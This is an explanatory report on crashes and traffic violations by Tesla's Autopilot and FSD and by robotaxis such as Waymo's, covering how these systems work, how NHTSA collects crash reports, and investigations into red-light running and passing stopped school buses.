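# Patterns in Reported Crashes of Robotaxis and Tesla Driver Assistance

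## What are these systems, and where do the crash reports come from?

In automated driving, software uses sensor data to do some or all of a human driver's work. Most of the automated-driving crashes reported in America involve either driver assistance in private cars or robotaxis. Tesla sells private cars with Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring, and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), which also handles city streets, traffic signals and turns. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, and Avride, which operates in Texas, run robotaxis, which are passenger cars whose software does all the driving. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, abandoned their robotaxi programmes.

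Two federal agencies write most of the documents about these systems' crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can require recalls. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently and can only make recommendations.

### Who watches the road

The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) adopts its definitions. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, but the human driver must "remain fully and continuously engaged in the driving task". A Level 3 system drives by itself in some circumstances, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over as long as the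 car stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its developer designed it for. A Level 5 system would have no such limits. NHTSA groups Levels 3 to 5 together as automated driving systems. The robotaxis are at Level 4, and Autopilot and FSD are at Level 2.

The level depends on who is responsible for watching the road, not on how well the system drives. FSD is a Level 2 system because Tesla requires the driver to supervise it, even though it may cross a city without the driver touching the wheel. NHTSA counts a prototype as an automated driving system if the finished version is meant to be one, even while an employee sits on board to supervise. Tesla therefore appears in the records in both categories. Its customers' cars produce Level 2 reports, while Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, counted four new Tesla crash reports in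 the automated category. In September 2026 the company also began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals.

The person expected to catch errors differs between systems. With Level 2, it is the driver, who is usually the car's owner and has no special training. NHTSA states in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) that this driver remains fully responsible, including for obeying traffic law. The agency nevertheless opened that investigation to ask whether some of FSD's manoeuvres are so unexpected that the driver has no practical chance to intervene.

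A robotaxi under test has a safety operator, an employee in the vehicle who watches the road and takes over when necessary. Once the operator leaves the car, staff in an office can still help through remote assistance. They look at the camera feeds and tell the car, for example, whether it may go round a blocked lane, or suggest a path. The car's software normally keeps control of the steering and brakes, so remote staff are no substitute for somebody who can brake at once.

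That boundary is sometimes unclear. One of the Tesla reports that Walford described is classified as a remote-operator collision, which suggests that someone outside the car was directing it, though the label does not establish what that person did. Federal guidance on the subject is still to come. NHTSA staff said in March 2026 that they would open a docket on remote assistance in the following months, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog.

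### One stopped car, step by step

A car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres per second) needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes firmly, at 6 metres per second squared (the distance is the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). It travels another 29 metres for each second before the brakes act. With a one-second delay, the software has to start responding to a stopped car in its lane from roughly 100 metres away. In the conventional design, it does this with a chain of separate modules.

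The chain starts with the sensors. Cameras record shape and colour, but the software must infer distance from the images. Radar measures distance and closing speed well but is poor at measuring shape, so the signal from a stopped car can be much like that from a sign or a bridge. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Robotaxi developers generally combine all three, while Tesla's current cars rely mainly on cameras. Low sun, darkness, spray or dirt can spoil the measurements. A lorry in front can also hide the stopped car until the lorry changes lane, when much less than 100 metres may be left.

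Perception turns the measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as "car" or "cyclist". It also tracks each object from one moment to the next. It can miss the stopped car, put it in the wrong place, such as in the next lane or 30 metres too far away, or give it a class that is wrong or keeps changing.

The prediction stage then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. A stationary car could be broken down, waiting in a queue or about to pull away. The software may brake too gently if it wrongly predicts that the car will pull away.

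Planning chooses the car's own path and speed by weighing the risk of collision against traffic rules, comfort and progress. A planner can make mistakes even with perfect information, such as trying to squeeze through a gap that is too narrow. A car that brakes hard for every doubtful object will cause rear-end crashes, so engineers set a threshold of confidence below which it does not brake. If the threshold is too high, the car responds late to other cars that are really there.

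The last step is control, which converts the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle. This step can fail if the brakes act late or too weakly, or if the road is more slippery than the software assumed.

Each of these faults can cause the same damage, and a witness or a police officer cannot tell them apart. A fault in one stage can also affect the stages after it. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the NTSB's account of Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona. The perception system detected the pedestrian about six seconds before impact but kept switching her class among vehicle, bicycle and unknown, and neither the prediction system nor the planning system found a reasonable way to avoid her. By this account, the crash cannot be put down to a failure to detect her, or to the planner alone. The summary is second-hand, and it wrongly dates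 the crash to October instead of March.

The other design replaces most of the chain with a single neural network that turns camera images into a path or driving commands. Engineers train it on recordings of driving, adjusting a very large number of internal values, called weights, until its output resembles what good drivers did in the same situations. Tesla has described recent versions of FSD this way.

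Faults are harder to locate in an end-to-end network. With separate modules, an engineer can check the log to see whether the stopped car was on the object list, at what distance, and whether the software predicted that it would move. An end-to-end network need not contain an object list. Its intermediate values are arrays of numbers with no assigned meaning, and failing to detect the car may not be a separate event from detecting it but failing to brake. Developers can also train the network to output a list of objects for the driver's screen or for debugging, but a car's appearance on the screen does not prove that detecting it affected the braking command.

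After a crash, an engineer may be able to fix a modular system by correcting one rule or threshold. A trained network usually has to be retrained on more examples, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the crash. The difference is one of degree, because the perception module in a modular system is normally a neural network itself, and many real systems mix the two approaches.

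### How a crash enters the record

The oldest way to report a crash to NHTSA is to file a complaint, which anyone can do using a form called the Vehicle Owner Questionnaire. The agency also follows media reports. Manufacturers were already sending it periodic "early warning" reports of deaths and injuries, but NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that these were of little use for automation because they arrived quarterly, covered only cases in which a third party had made a claim or alleged a defect, and did not identify the cars that had these systems.

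In 2021, NHTSA issued the Standing General Order, which requires named manufacturers, developers and operators to report certain crashes. The duty applies if the system was in use at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so it still applies if the driver grabs the wheel at the last second. A failed attempt to switch the system on counts as use. The order also covers crashes in which the car touched nothing but allegedly contributed, for example by braking so sharply that two other vehicles collided.

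The current thresholds come from the third amendment, which NHTSA issued on 24 April 2025 and put into effect on 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a person taken to hospital, an air bag deployment, or a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
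| Only property damage, probably over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated car was alone or struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only property damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash, and the injury, air bag deployment or tow can involve any vehicle in the crash. Under the previous version, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user. NHTSA extended this deadline partly because its own follow-up often did not begin for several days. The previous version also covered every crash of an automated driving system, however minor, and every Level 2 crash in which a vehicle was towed.

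Dropping the tow-truck criterion for Level 2 drew the sharpest criticism. Consumer Reports argued in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the department should have strengthened the programme instead of scaling back its requirements. The objection has force because a Tesla on Autopilot can hit a barrier hard enough to need towing, and Tesla no longer has to report the crash if no air bag fires and nobody goes to hospital. A robotaxi operator would still have to report the same crash within five days.

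In May 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) answered fourteen public comments and kept the order in its current form. The agency rejected one commenter's request to drop Level 2 systems and, citing the burden on companies, declined to add near misses. It plans a regulation that would make the order permanent. Without one, the duty to report ends in April 2028, three years after the amendment.

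NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, so the order covers only crashes that involve a physical impact. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody, or a Tesla runs a red light through an empty junction, the order doesn't require a report. NHTSA learns of such events only through complaints, the press, video or its own questions to the company.

The reports that companies do file may be unverified or incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that "notice" of a crash can be a customer's e-mail, a news story or a lawsuit, and that the company must file whether or not it has verified or agrees with the information. It must send an update if it learns something new, but it does not have to look for more information. Robotaxi operators usually have detailed recordings of their own vehicles, while the maker of a privately owned Level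 2 car may never hear of a crash. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three of the details outside readers would most want: the software version, the narrative, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

### From a report to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation screens this material and opens a preliminary evaluation when it sees a possible pattern. The file on FSD and traffic violations, PE25012, is typical. ("PE" stands for preliminary evaluation and "25" for 2025.) NHTSA opened it on 7 October 2025 based on 58 incidents, 44 from complaints and 14 from Standing General Order reports and the media, in an estimated population of 2.9 million cars. The agency said it would assess the scope, frequency and possible consequences of the behaviour. Opening an evaluation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. The Avride evaluation of May 2026 began similarly,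 after NHTSA reviewed the company's crash reports and footage of several incidents.

During an evaluation, the agency sends the manufacturer questions and requests for data. It may then close the file or upgrade it to an engineering analysis, a longer stage in which the agency does more detailed technical work and sometimes runs its own tests. If the evidence points to a safety defect, the manufacturer usually files a recall itself, often after pressure from the agency. The remedy for automated cars is commonly a software update, so a recalled car may never need to go to a workshop.

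The best-documented case to go through the later stages is Autopilot's, and NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) gives the dates. Starting on 16 October 2023, the agency held a series of meetings with Tesla to present its observations from engineering analysis EA22002. On 12 December Tesla filed recall 23V838, with a five-part remedy that mostly changed warnings and driver monitoring. By May 2024 NHTSA had opened a recall query, which investigates whether a remedy worked, and had a preliminary count of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. In tests with the cabin camera covered, its engineers could not identify any difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. A recall shows only that a company has proposed a fix, and NHTSA does not always investigate whether the fix worked.

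An audit query looks similar on paper but has a different purpose. NHTSA opened *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) to examine the basis on which Tesla had certified that the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and none currently tests how well the software drives. NHTSA's administrator told Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, that he wants to finalise requirements for driving behaviour before the end of President Trump's term. Until then, NHTSA deals with bad driving by software case by case, through recalls and enforcement.

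The NTSB, which works outside this sequence, selects a small number of crashes, reconstructs each one, and publishes a report with a probable cause and recommendations. It cannot order a recall, and NHTSA does not have to follow its recommendations. In March 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, the NTSB reported on two fatal crashes of cars with Level 2 systems, blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, and recommended that NHTSA write safety regulations for such systems. By late June, NHTSA had not responded.

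### How much each document proves

The same crash can appear in several of these documents, with stronger claims in some than in others. Readers can usually tell from the wording how strong each claim is.

An allegation is a claim that nobody with access to the car's data has confirmed. Owner complaints, lawsuits and most press accounts are allegations in this sense. NHTSA uses the word the same way in its FSD file, which describes complaints "alleging" that a car failed to stop for a red signal. Owners may be right, and may have video, but they can be mistaken about whether the system was on and can rarely say which part of the software failed.

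The manufacturer's account rests on better data, but the manufacturer has an interest in the outcome. Such accounts include recall filings and most crash narratives under the Standing General Order, although a company sometimes has to pass on an allegation it has not checked. Filing a recall commits the company to the position that a safety defect exists, but the company chooses how to describe it. For the Autopilot defect, Tesla wrote that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". This wording emphasises the driver's misuse, and an NHTSA engineer might well have described the problem differently.

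A regulator's concern is NHTSA's reason for investigating further. NHTSA words these concerns cautiously, saying that incidents "appeared" to involve a certain behaviour or that a problem "may be repeatable". A concern means that trained investigators have seen enough to spend time on the matter, not that they have confirmed a cause, and some investigations close without a recall. The file may later include stronger evidence, such as test results or an analysis of crash data, which deserves more weight than the opening summary.

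The NTSB issues a finding of probable cause after examining the vehicle, the recorded data, the road and the people involved. The finding is the strongest statement in the public record about why a particular crash happened. But it covers only one crash, often comes long after the software has changed, and cannot show how common the same fault is in the rest of the fleet. Most crashes in NHTSA's files have no such finding, so the best available evidence is the company's own description of what its car did.

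## Why do automated cars run red lights?

To obey a traffic signal, a car's software has to find the light, read it, work out whether it applies to the car's lane, judge whether it will change before the car arrives, and then stop the car and keep it stopped. A mistake at any step can make the car enter the junction on red. Most of the public evidence is a video of that moment or a few lines written afterwards, so it is usually much clearer that a car ran a red light than why it did.

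### What obeying a signal takes

The lamps in American traffic signals are usually 30 centimetres across. At 100 metres, a lamp that size is about seven pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image from a camera with a 50-degree field of view. The software has to distinguish those pixels from brake lights, shop signs and the signals at the next junction. Many robotaxi developers make this easier by giving the software a detailed map of where each signal stands, which narrows the part of the image it has to search. But if the city has moved a signal since the map was made, the software may search the wrong place, and if the signal is new, it may not search at all.

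Tesla relies more on the cameras. *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a chapter of an older Model Y manual, warns that even Tesla's latest maps lack some traffic lights, and that the car may ignore a junction if a tree, large vehicle, hill or bend hides it from the cameras. Tesla still says that keeping the maps current improves accuracy. In the Model S chapter on its website, Tesla calls the feature a beta that works best on roads its cars frequently use. NHTSA's FSD investigation also covers this feature. The manuals don't explain how the latest FSD software weighs the map against the camera images.

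Once the software has found the lamp, it has to identify the colour. Low sun can wash out the colours or make a lamp look lit when it is off. LED lamps often flicker too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can record one as dark. Software therefore usually compares several images before choosing a colour. It also needs a rule for when it cannot identify one. Most US states require drivers to treat a dark signal as a stop sign, so the software should not treat a failure to detect a colour as a green light.

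An automated car's software can identify every traffic light correctly and still match one to the wrong lane. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction in a left-turn lane with a red arrow, and the lane to its right, which goes straight on, has a round green light. The car's cameras find both lights, and its software classifies them correctly. If the software then assigns the green light to the left lane, the planner will treat the turn as permitted, and the car will cross the path of oncoming traffic that probably has a green light as well.

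An engineer who checked only the detections in that car's log would find no error. The driver's screen might also show both lamps in the right colours. The mistake lies in the link between lamp and lane, and it can arise in several ways:

- The lamps may hang in a row over the middle of the junction, with no lamp directly above its own lane.
- The car may misjudge its sideways position by one lane width, about 3.5 metres.
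- A map that stores the links may contain a wrong one, or roadworks may have shifted the lanes.
- The navigation route may call for going straight on while the car is in the left lane, and the software may pick the lamp that suits the route.

A car in the right-hand lane can also make the opposite mistake, obeying the red arrow and stopping at a green light, where the car behind may hit it. Tesla's manual warns that its feature may stop at green lights but doesn't give a reason.

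When a light turns yellow, an automated car's software has to predict how long the yellow will last, because the duration differs between junctions and the car can't detect it in advance. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph (20 metres per second) and is 95 metres from the line when the light turns yellow. It could stop in about 87 metres by braking comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, after a one-second delay. But it would reach the line in 4.75 seconds at its current speed, so software that predicts a five-second yellow may let it continue. If the yellow lasts only four seconds, the car will enter the junction three-quarters of a second after the light turns red.

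Finally, a car that has stopped at a red light has to stay stopped. Software can wrongly set off when the next lane gets a green light, the car in front pulls away, or the cross traffic clears. Networks that learn from recordings of human driving have an extra difficulty, because most of the United States allows drivers to turn right on red after a full stop. The recordings will therefore include many cars that stopped at a red light and then legally drove on, and the network has to learn which lanes, directions and signs make that legal. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether this has contributed to FSD's violations.

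### Uber in San Francisco, 2016

On 14 December 2016, the day Uber introduced its self-driving cars in San Francisco, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one running a red light on Third Street. The San Francisco Examiner obtained the video from sources at the taxi company, according to its account in the AI Incident Database. Worland (2016) reported the next morning, in *Uber's Self-Driving Car Ran a Red Light in San Francisco*, that Uber blamed the person in the driver's seat. The company said it had suspended an employee, and a spokeswoman cited the incident as a reason to build self-driving cars.

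The New York Times published a different account in February 2017, based on two unnamed employees and on internal documents its reporters had seen. The blogger Gruber (2017) quotes the main passage. According to the newspaper, the car was driving itself when it ran the light, and Uber's mapping programs had not recognised six signals in and around the city. The newspaper quoted the words "the car went through a red light" from the documents.

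Later retellings exaggerated the claim. Morris (2017), in *Uber's Self-Driving Systems, Not Human Drivers, Missed At Least Six Red Lights*, described six unrecognised traffic lights as six missed red ones. The quoted passage does not establish that, because some of the lights may have been green when the cars reached them, or the safety operator may have braked. The passage supports one violation, the one on the video, and a wider weakness in recognising signals.

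The mention of mapping programs suggests that the software failed to find the traffic light, perhaps because the map omitted or misplaced it. This is a guess, since the published passage doesn't explain what the programs did. If it is right, Uber could have fixed the problem at each of the six lights by correcting the map, but the software would have been no better at noticing other lights missing from the map.

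Uber's first explanation named only the safety operator, although failures by the software and its supervisor can both contribute to the same violation. The explanation could be defended in a narrow sense, because the operator was there to brake if the software didn't, and the operator did not stop the car. But the Examiner had understood Uber to mean that a human was driving, and Gruber argues that the company worded its statement carefully to mislead.

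California requires companies that test under its permits to report when a car leaves autonomous mode. The Drive noted that these reports would have settled whether the car was in autonomous mode, but that Uber moved its cars to Arizona rather than comply with the state's rules. Because there was no collision, the event would not require a Standing General Order report even today. The evidence that the software was at fault therefore comes only from the newspaper's sources. It is good evidence, since it includes the company's own documents, but no investigator has published a finding based on the car's data.

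### Tesla's FSD and investigation PE25012

The largest public file on red lights is PE25012, the FSD investigation that NHTSA opened in October 2025. Its opening summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), covers 58 incidents, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA sorted most of the incidents by behaviour.

| Reported behaviour | Owner complaints | Standing General Order reports | Media reports |
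|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to stop or stay stopped at a red light, or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered or tried to enter opposing lanes, or turned the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All incidents at opening, October 2025 | 44 | 11 | 3 |
| All reports in NHTSA's letter of December 2025 | 62 | 14 | 4 |

The behaviours overlap because one car can commit several violations in the same incident. For example, the crash reports for the three behaviours add up to twelve, but NHTSA lists only eleven at the opening. In some of the 18 red-light complaints, owners alleged that the car had run the light, while others may describe a car that did not stop fully or showed the wrong colour on its screen.

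The six red-light crashes are the most serious part of the file. In each, a Tesla with FSD on drove through a red signal into the junction and collided with other vehicles. Four of the crashes injured people. NHTSA said that in at least some of these incidents, FSD seemed to have stopped the car fully before driving into the junction.

A car that never detects a signal will usually drive through without slowing, so one that stops and then sets off has probably detected the red light at some point. It may then have followed a green light meant for the next lane, misread its own light later, or set off because of a fault in the software that controls when it moves. But it might also have stopped only because of a queue ahead, and followed when the queue moved. The public summary doesn't identify which cars had a clear road ahead. The complaints about the wrong colour on the screen suggest a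 different fault, in reading the light, so the file probably contains more than one kind of failure.

The reports of lane errors may be related to the reports of running red lights. Software that drives a car straight on from a turn-only lane has identified either the lane or its permitted directions incorrectly, and it needs both to choose the right traffic light. If it chooses the light that matches its intended route, the car can go straight on because other lanes have a green light, even though the arrow for its own lane is red. The incidents with cars in opposing lanes also involve the road layout, but they can happen where there is no traffic light. NHTSA has not claimed that the three behaviours have the same cause.

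NHTSA has not confirmed most of the individual reports. The complaints are allegations, and the crash narratives come from Tesla. The three media reports that NHTSA listed were a MotorTrend long-term review, a Business Insider comparison of Tesla with Waymo, and a Forbes test drive. In several complaints, drivers said FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do. NHTSA also extended its review to railway crossings, where a similar failure could put a car in front of a train.

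On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla eleven questions. *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) shows that the agency had 80 reports by then, 38% more than in October. Electrek (2026) overstated the increase as 60%, while Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* understated it by comparing the 62 complaints in the new letter with the 58 reports of all kinds in the old summary. News of the investigation may have prompted owners to report incidents from months earlier, so the increase does not necessarily mean that violations had become more common.

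The questions matter more than the new total, because the answers could separate the possible causes. For each crash, NHTSA asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including:

- how the software classified each signal and lane marking, and whether it was right;
- whether its perception conflicted with the map;
- which path and lane it planned to take, and whether the car stopped first;
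- what it displayed to the driver, and what warnings it gave;
- how the driver used the steering wheel, brake and accelerator.

For the left-turning car at the two-lane junction, such a timeline would show a correctly classified red arrow and a planned left turn at the same moment. If the car had misread the signal, the timeline would show a wrong classification. If the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator, the last item would show it. These distinctions could be harder to draw in an end-to-end network. NHTSA also asked Tesla how many miles were driven with FSD on, which is needed to turn the reports into a rate, and whether it thought an attentive driver could have intervened.

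According to Ott, Tesla's general position is that it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to take over at any time. This is an argument about responsibility and does not explain why a car would start moving at a red light.

Tesla's detailed answers were due on 19 January 2026, but a week before the deadline the company asked for more time on every question except the first, which was mostly about production numbers. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gives Tesla's reasons. A keyword search had returned a large number of records, most of them unrelated to traffic violations, and staff still had to check 8,313 of them by hand at about 300 a day. That figure therefore doesn't show how many violations Tesla knew about. For the more detailed questions, the company expected to process only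 ten incidents a week. It also complained that NHTSA had sent it three large requests in quick succession.

NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February and then extended parts of it again. In February, it gave Tesla until 9 March to hand over video and vehicle data. In early March, it gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its tests and design changes. NHTSA also agreed that those answers would cover only FSD (Supervised), although the investigation also includes the older FSD (Beta). Later that month, it set a series of dates for the crash timelines, ending on 17 April.

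If Tesla kept to this schedule, NHTSA has had the evidence it asked for since the spring of 2026. Tesla's answers do not appear to be public. The investigation appears to have ended the year as a preliminary evaluation, with no announced recall, but the evidence for that status is thin. UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* still listed the investigation among the agency's actions on Tesla in October 2026 and mentioned no outcome. The FSD investigation that NHTSA upgraded to an engineering analysis in March 2026 is a separate one about crashes in poor visibility, as Electrek explained at the time.

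Tesla's answers may stay secret even after NHTSA reaches a decision. In the visibility investigation, the agency published no version of one Tesla reply because the company had requested confidential treatment for all of it (*Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025*, 2025). If the same happens here, outsiders may learn NHTSA's decision without seeing the timelines that would let them check the cause.

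### Waymo's red-light cases

There is much less evidence on Waymo. In 2026, a driver in Dallas filmed a Waymo robotaxi on Irving Boulevard as it edged forward, apparently to turn, and then drove into the junction on red through moving traffic. Other drivers avoided it and nobody was hurt. According to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*, Waymo told the station that the light was "heavily dimmed" when seen from the right-turn lane and that the company was working on the problem.

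The video is good evidence that the robotaxi entered on red. Waymo's explanation, that the lamp was dim, is plausible, but no investigator has published a check of it against the car's recordings. It is also incomplete. A dim lamp can explain why the software had low confidence in the colour, but a driver who is unsure of the colour is supposed to stop, and the car went. Either the software misread the lamp with high confidence, or its confidence was low and the car continued anyway. Better cameras or image processing might fix the first fault, while the second calls for a more cautious planner.

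The car's lane may also affect how bright a signal looks. Traffic engineers sometimes fit signals with louvres or special lenses so that only drivers in one lane can see them clearly. A lamp that looks dim from the right-turn lane could be faulty or dirty, or it could be meant for another lane. Waymo did not specify which in its statement.

A remote worker can also send a robotaxi through a red light. According to Waymo, this happened in January 2024, when one of its cars entered a junction after a wrong instruction from remote staff. An approaching moped rider fell, apparently while reacting to the car, but did not hit it. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a similar mistake in Austin two years later. The NTSB's preliminary finding was that a remote agent wrongly told a robotaxi waiting at a school bus that the bus's signals were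 not active.

Cases like these need a different remedy from the one in Dallas. The car may have read the signal correctly, or had good reason to request help, and then followed a wrong answer from remote staff. More training for the perception software would not prevent that. Waymo could stop remote staff from overriding a signal that the car has identified as red with high confidence, but the car would then be stuck if the light was broken, which is one of the situations where it needs their help.

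Searching crash reports for "Waymo" and "red light" would give a misleading count of robotaxis running red lights, because it would include crashes in which another driver ran the light. In one serious crash in San Francisco in November 2023, a driver fleeing the California Highway Patrol ran a red light and hit a driverless Waymo and another car, then struck two pedestrians. The robotaxi had entered the intersection on green, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, as summarised in The Machine Record's *A car fleeing a California Highway Patrol pursuit ran a red light*.

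### Joppa, and what a local fix can prove

Several of the incidents in NHTSA's FSD file happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. The agency established this with help from the Maryland Transportation Authority and State Police, and took it as a sign that the problem "may be repeatable". It did not publish the number of incidents there, the lanes involved or the software versions.

The cluster is unlikely to be a coincidence. The United States has roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic signals. If 25 red-light reports (the total of the table's first row) were spread among them at random, the chance that any two would share a junction would be about one in a thousand. The real chance is higher, because people use FSD much more in some places than in others and police who have dealt with one such crash may look out for the next, but a shared cause is still more likely than coincidence.

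When several cars run a red light at the same junction, a dirty camera or a passing hardware fault is a less likely cause, because it would not normally recur in other cars at the same spot. At least four explanations remain. The map could have the wrong lamp or lane for that junction. The arrangement of the lamps could confuse the trained network, and every Tesla with the same software and hardware would tend to make the same mistake there because they all have the same network. Low sun or an obstruction could make the lamps hard to see. The junction could also confuse drivers, who then see the wrong light turn green and press the accelerator themselves.

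Further evidence could distinguish between these explanations. If the map was wrong, correcting it should end the violations even in cars whose driving software has not changed. If the network was at fault, the same error should appear at other junctions with a similar layout. Failures caused by low sun should cluster at certain times of day, and pedal data would show how the drivers contributed. NHTSA asked Tesla for most of this evidence, including the map version, location and local time for each incident.

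The agency wrote in October 2025 that it understood Tesla had taken action on the Joppa junction, but it didn't describe the action or report any test of it. A corrected map entry, or an instruction that applied only there, could make that junction safe without changing how the cars behave at similar ones. Retraining the network could help more widely. But if Tesla had added many recordings from Joppa to the training data, good behaviour there would show only that the network had learned that junction. A convincing test would compare the old and new software at other junctions that have the same arrangement of lamps and lanes and that engineers had not used in making the fix.

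Local repairs also depend on somebody noticing the problem. NHTSA learned of the problem in Joppa after repeated incidents and with the help of the police. Tesla may never hear of a car that runs a red light once, late at night on an empty road. A company that fixes junctions one at a time after complaints will therefore tend to fix the busy ones first, and new complaints could fall even if the underlying fault remained.

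Waymo promised to address the Dallas light, but it is also unclear whether it meant that one light or all dim lights. A formal recall at least applies to the whole fleet, but *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether Waymo's 2025 software recall over school buses had worked.

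## Why do robotaxis pass stopped school buses?

When a school bus stops to load or unload children, its red lamps and stop arm require other drivers to wait. Waymo's robotaxis have repeatedly driven past such buses. The publicly documented cases are mostly in Austin and Atlanta. In 2025 Waymo traced the problem to software that made waiting cars start moving too early, and it updated every affected car. The violations continued, and at least one followed a wrong answer from a remote worker.

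### A signal that moves

Unlike a traffic light, which a developer can map, a school bus can stop at almost any kerb. The software has to distinguish it from a city bus, which drivers may usually pass, and read its lamps. Most American school buses flash amber lamps as they slow down, then flash red ones and swing out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side. A single camera image may catch the lamps between flashes. The stop arm is hard to see edge-on, and other traffic can hide it.

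The signal also applies to more lanes than a traffic light does. In Texas, vehicles must stop when a school bus is loading or unloading students with its red lamps flashing and stop signs out, as a district police officer explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Oncoming traffic must also stop unless a barrier or a strip of land divides the road. A car may therefore have to wait for a bus facing it from two lanes away, even though its own lane is clear. The rules for divided roads differ between states, so software written for one state's rules may break another's.

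Staying stopped is probably the hardest part. When a delivery van blocks the lane, a good driver waits a moment and then goes round it, and engineers work hard to keep robotaxis from getting stuck behind such vehicles. Going round a stopped school bus in the same way is illegal. No green light marks the end of the wait, so the software has to establish that the stop arm has folded back and that the lamps are off, rather than between flashes or hidden by a passing lorry.

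### From the Atlanta video to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi with no safety operator drove around a school bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. The television station WXIA aired video of the incident, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street on the bus's right and stopped. It then steered right to clear the bus's front corner, turned left across the front of the bus, and drove down the road past the bus's left side. On the way, it passed close to the students and to the crossing control arm, a bar that swings out from the front bumper to keep children where the bus driver can see them.

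From the side street, the car probably had a poor view of the bus's lamps, which face forwards and backwards, and of the stop arm on the far side. That might explain why the car set off, but not why it kept going after rounding the front of the bus, where the lamps and the arm should have been in plain view.

NHTSA opened its preliminary evaluation, PE25013, on 17 October based on that one report. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before. The school districts had already recorded some. Atlanta's public schools had six cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had more cases, and its evidence was better because all 519 of its buses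 carry cameras that film passing cars.

On 5 November, Waymo wrote to Austin ISD about software updates that were meant to solve the problem. The district replied on 20 November that it had counted 19 violations since the school year began, five of them after Waymo's letter, and concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). The five violations were weak evidence for that, because the cars involved may have had the old software. The district's videos end on 14 November (FOX 7 Austin, *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*), and Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November. But the district had good reason to feel misled, since it had understood on 5 November that the updates were already in place.

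Four days later, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had stopped operating during school hours, had a fix, and would file a recall. Waymo announced the recall on 5 December and filed it on 10 December as 25E-084, covering 3,067 vehicles. It had finished the repair more than three weeks before the filing, so the filing did not change the software in any car.

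The Austin violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* put the total at 24 by mid-January 2026, while Education Week (2026) reported 23. On 23 January, the NTSB opened its own investigation. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date of 17 November 2025.

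None of these documents reports a collision. Waymo stated in the recall filing that none had occurred, Atlanta's schools reported no injuries, and the NTSB found no crash in the incident it has described in detail. The robotaxi that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026 is a separate case. Waymo also said that a car's sensors could still fully detect pedestrians while the car was passing a bus. That lowers the risk, but no sensor on the car can detect a child hidden behind the bus. In one of the Austin videos, a robotaxi passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

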